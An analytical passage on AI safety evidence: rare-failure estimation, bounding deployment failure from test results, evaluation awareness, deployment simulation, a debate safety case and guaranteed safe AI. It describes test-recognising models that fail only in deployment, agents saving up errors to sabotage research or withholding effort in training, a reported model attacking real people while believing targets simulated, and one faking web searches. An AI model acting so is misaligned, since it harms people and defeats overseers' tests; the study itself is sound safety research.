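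To save samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample from this altered model and correct for the alteration. If the original model gives response x with probability p(x) and the altered one gives it with probability q(x), the estimate is the average of

harm(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where harm(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose a harmful response has probability 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered one. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 responses to see the failure even once on average. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

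It also showed that an accurate estimate for one prompt can be far off for a slightly different one. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. The most harmful of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised that estimate to 1.5 in 1,000.

Other methods can estimate the probability of much rarer events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes the model's weights instead of its activations, and tests it on events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the paper's most easily checked experiments, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training is counted. The two models in these experiments were small, because checking the answers takes so many samples. The main danger is that the altered model may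 seldom fail in some of the ways the original does. The estimate is then usually too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid the altered model by taking more samples from partial responses that seem to be heading towards the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities, so nine steps with probabilities of one in ten give an overall probability of one in a billion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on methods from statistical physics, but in a comparison by Yang and colleagues, its sampling technique found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

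### A model that chooses when to fail

A language model's failures can depend on the input it receives and on the random choices it makes while writing a response. Tail estimation works fairly well for the random choices, even if the model is hostile. If a model failed at random once in a million responses, its weights would still determine that probability, and an evaluator with access to them could in principle estimate it. The evaluator would also need a judge that recognises the harm. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that a judge misses.

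The input is a bigger problem, because the model sees it before responding. Suppose the plant's planner makes a dangerous move whenever a command carries a date after the planner's release, and never otherwise. The elicitation probability is 0% for every test prompt and 100% for every real command. The forecasting method has no failures to extrapolate from, and importance sampling on the test prompts correctly shows only that the planner is safe on those prompts.

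Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that someone is testing it, every test result depends on that policy. The results together can reveal no more about the model than the policy does. This is the most extreme form of a common cause, and 100,000 clean trials may then provide no more evidence than a few.

### From the test rate to the deployment rate

Even if the model is not adversarial, a test with no failures does not limit the failure rate in deployment unless there is some link between the test inputs and the deployment inputs. The model might fail only on inputs that are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all of deployment. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to ordinary users' requests.

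One possible link is a limit on how much commoner any input can be in deployment. Let T(x) be the probability of input x in the test, D(x) its probability in deployment, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. Suppose that no input is more than R times likelier in deployment, so D(x) ≤ R × T(x) for every x. Then

deployment failure rate = Σ D(x) f(x) ≤ R × Σ T(x) f(x) = R × test failure rate.

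The argument assumes nothing about f, so it holds even for a model that picks the worst inputs on which to fail. At worst, such a model fails only on inputs that are exactly R times likelier in deployment than in testing. This restores the split between adversarial and stochastic assumptions, with the model treated as worst-case and the inputs as random. The condition is the same kind of limit as the one on a smoothed adversary.

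If R is 10, then 299 clean trials show only that the deployment failure rate is below 10%. To claim 1%, the developer needs a test failure rate below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 clean trials. An attacker can make R enormous by sending one carefully chosen input over and over. If that input had a probability of one in a billion in the test, R is a billion. (Prompt injection is one way to deliver such an input.)

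The bound holds only if x includes everything the model can see, such as the date, the available tools, the files and the earlier conversation. If the model can recognise every test, no deployment input could have occurred in the test. D(x) is then positive where T(x) is zero, and no finite R satisfies the condition. The model could pass every test and fail every time in deployment.

Test results can also be badly misleading when a model recognises tests imperfectly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. It labelled 99.99% of the conversations in a set of tests for scheming as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. A model that misbehaved whenever the label was "real" would fail in about 95% of real conversations and 0.01% of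 the tests, so R would have to be at least about 9,000. This figure is rough because only about one test conversation in 10,000 was labelled "real", and the judge read the responses as well as the inputs.

A developer may still get a useful bound if few deployment inputs are easy to distinguish from test inputs. Let δ be the share of deployment inputs that are more than R times as likely in deployment as in the test, and assume that the model always fails on them. The deployment failure rate is then at most R × (test failure rate) + δ. If δ is 0.1%, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the bound, but if δ is 95%, the bound is too high to be useful.

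### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

A common reply is that a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which compliance rates differed by more than one percentage point between the two settings for only five. It also cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that stated suspicion had a limited effect on behaviour. But OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

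*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model that believes it is being tested may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In the second case the test overstates the danger. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

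A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model says it suspects a test, both in tests and in real use, but cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts to some extent.

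If a model really ignores the difference between tests and use, the developer can omit from x the cues that reveal a test, which may reduce R to a manageable size. This is a fair way to estimate how an ordinary model will behave, but it doesn't support a worst-case bound because it relies on evidence about the model's own strategy. A hostile planner could behave identically in tests and in use for months, until it received a command that made a dangerous move worthwhile. The 25-model comparison provides little evidence about such a planner.

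### Tests drawn from real conversations

Developers can lower R by making tests resemble real use. Williams and colleagues do this with deployment simulation, in which they remove identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and have a new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests. If a model's failures depended only on this label, its deployment failure rate could therefore be at most about 1.05 times its test rate. But a different cue might separate simulated from real conversations much better. For example, only conversations in deployment can mention events that happened after the test.

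The method gave fairly good forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour. For categories whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, it predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for forecasts based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the method did not beat a forecast of no change on the overall score the researchers had chosen in advance.

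The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and real software, which they think engineers can fix. If the simulated software had matched the real software perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

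Deployment simulations are unlikely to catch very rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks and deployment simulation for risks common enough to show up in ordinary traffic. This leaves a gap in the evidence about rare, severe failures, where a safety claim needs it most. Tests aimed at severe failures tend to be easy to recognise, so R is large, while realistic tests contain too few opportunities for such failures.

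### A safety case based on debate

A safety case can also accept that some errors will remain and argue that the system can't use them to do much harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

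The developer trains the agent through a debate game between two AI players. The prover defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each claim. Judging every possible line of argument would take far too long, so the game follows a single line, and a human or a model imitating a human judges only the final, simplest claim. The developer hopes that one well-played debate is good evidence of how the full argument would come out, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of which moves were best. The rewards should make honesty the best strategy for both players.

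Buhl and colleagues rest the safety case on four claims:

1. Training has brought both players close to their best strategies.
2. When both play that well, the agent makes errors in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Even the first claim holds only if players don't use certain hostile strategies. For example, a player might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. The second claim requires a game in which a player can't win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time.

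The third and fourth claims need a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the largest loss from one decision and k the number of decisions before the next round of training. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with the total at stake. A setting where one decision can destroy the plant doesn't qualify, because retraining would come too late. If a decision can cost at most $1,000 and the developer retrains the agent after every 50 decisions, a new kind of error costs at most $50,000 before training can correct it.

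For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible outcome. They then argue that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions in one run, which is more than the agent can manage. The average error rate is only weak evidence for this limit if the agent can choose when to make its errors. For example, if the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, an ε of 0.1% allows an average of one error per run.

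| Bad actions needed for sabotage (Z) | Chance per run, independent errors | Highest chance per run, errors saved up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 20 | Practically 0% | 5% |

In the middle row, the agent can make five errors in one run out of five and none in the others, which keeps its average at one error per run. Buhl and colleagues propose supporting the claim by calculating the expected number of bad actions. For a worst-case agent, the developer would also need a limit on the errors in each run, or a Z far above the average. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that errors could add up if the agent coordinates between runs.

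An average error rate is not enough when a single error is intolerable. Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the argument to such high-stakes settings. One is to apply debate to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. Generating many candidates might reduce the losses further, though they expect this to repair the fourth claim only partly. The other is to develop tools that find inputs on which the model would behave badly. Developers need such tools anyway to check for players that hold back in training, and they could also use them to produce training data much closer to deployment, which would lower R in the earlier bound.

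Buhl and colleagues also think that human judges may be less likely to miss severe errors than minor ones, in which case most of the remaining errors would be harmless. That is plausible for accidental errors, but a hostile agent would look for severe errors that the judges miss. They say they are far from confident in these extensions, and that even the low-stakes argument is not strong with current techniques.

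### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious kind of safety case with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model. If the proof covers every action the system can take, it also covers a system that recognises tests, so the developer needs no R for the system's behaviour.

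Later work has achieved something like this in narrow settings. Feng and colleagues' train shield models the world with a few equations of motion. Baheri and Wei's filter for AI agents needs only the possible tool calls and the probabilities of what follows them. Both methods assume the controller may behave in the worst possible way. Neither comes close to modeling what happens when an AI system advises a million people, whose reactions nobody can express as a short list of events with known probabilities.

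A proof that uses probabilities estimated from records also depends on how well those records represent deployment. Logs from one controller may contain little about the situations that another would create. Baheri and Wei assume that every controller gets the same response from the environment, which is doubtful when the environment includes people, who may well respond differently to a new model.

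### What laboratories treat as random

Most of the evidence that laboratories publish about their models consists of test results, including results that show no problems. Government testers report such results too. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed research sabotage in four leading models. The table compares this kind of evidence with the other arguments.

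| Argument | Treated as random | Treated as worst-case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean test, read as a failure rate | Inputs and the model's failures | Nothing |
| Forecast of Jones and colleagues | Inputs and the model's responses | Nothing |
| OpenAI's deployment simulation | Conversations and the model's responses | Nothing |
| Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, read as rates | Test scenarios and the model's responses | Nothing |
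| Test result multiplied by R | Inputs | The model's choice of inputs on which to fail |
| Debate safety case | How often errors occur | What each error leads to |
| Proof about a model of the world | Events with known probabilities | The system's actions and any events without probabilities |

Even when a test uses very hostile prompts, its failure rate is an average over those prompts. It supports a worst-case claim about the model only if there is an upper limit on R. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested, but says little about how this changed its behaviour or in which direction. A laboratory could at least publish, next to each clean result, how often a detector mistakes that test for real use and how often it correctly recognises real use. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a minimum for R, which shows when a clean result is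 too weak to support a worst-case claim.
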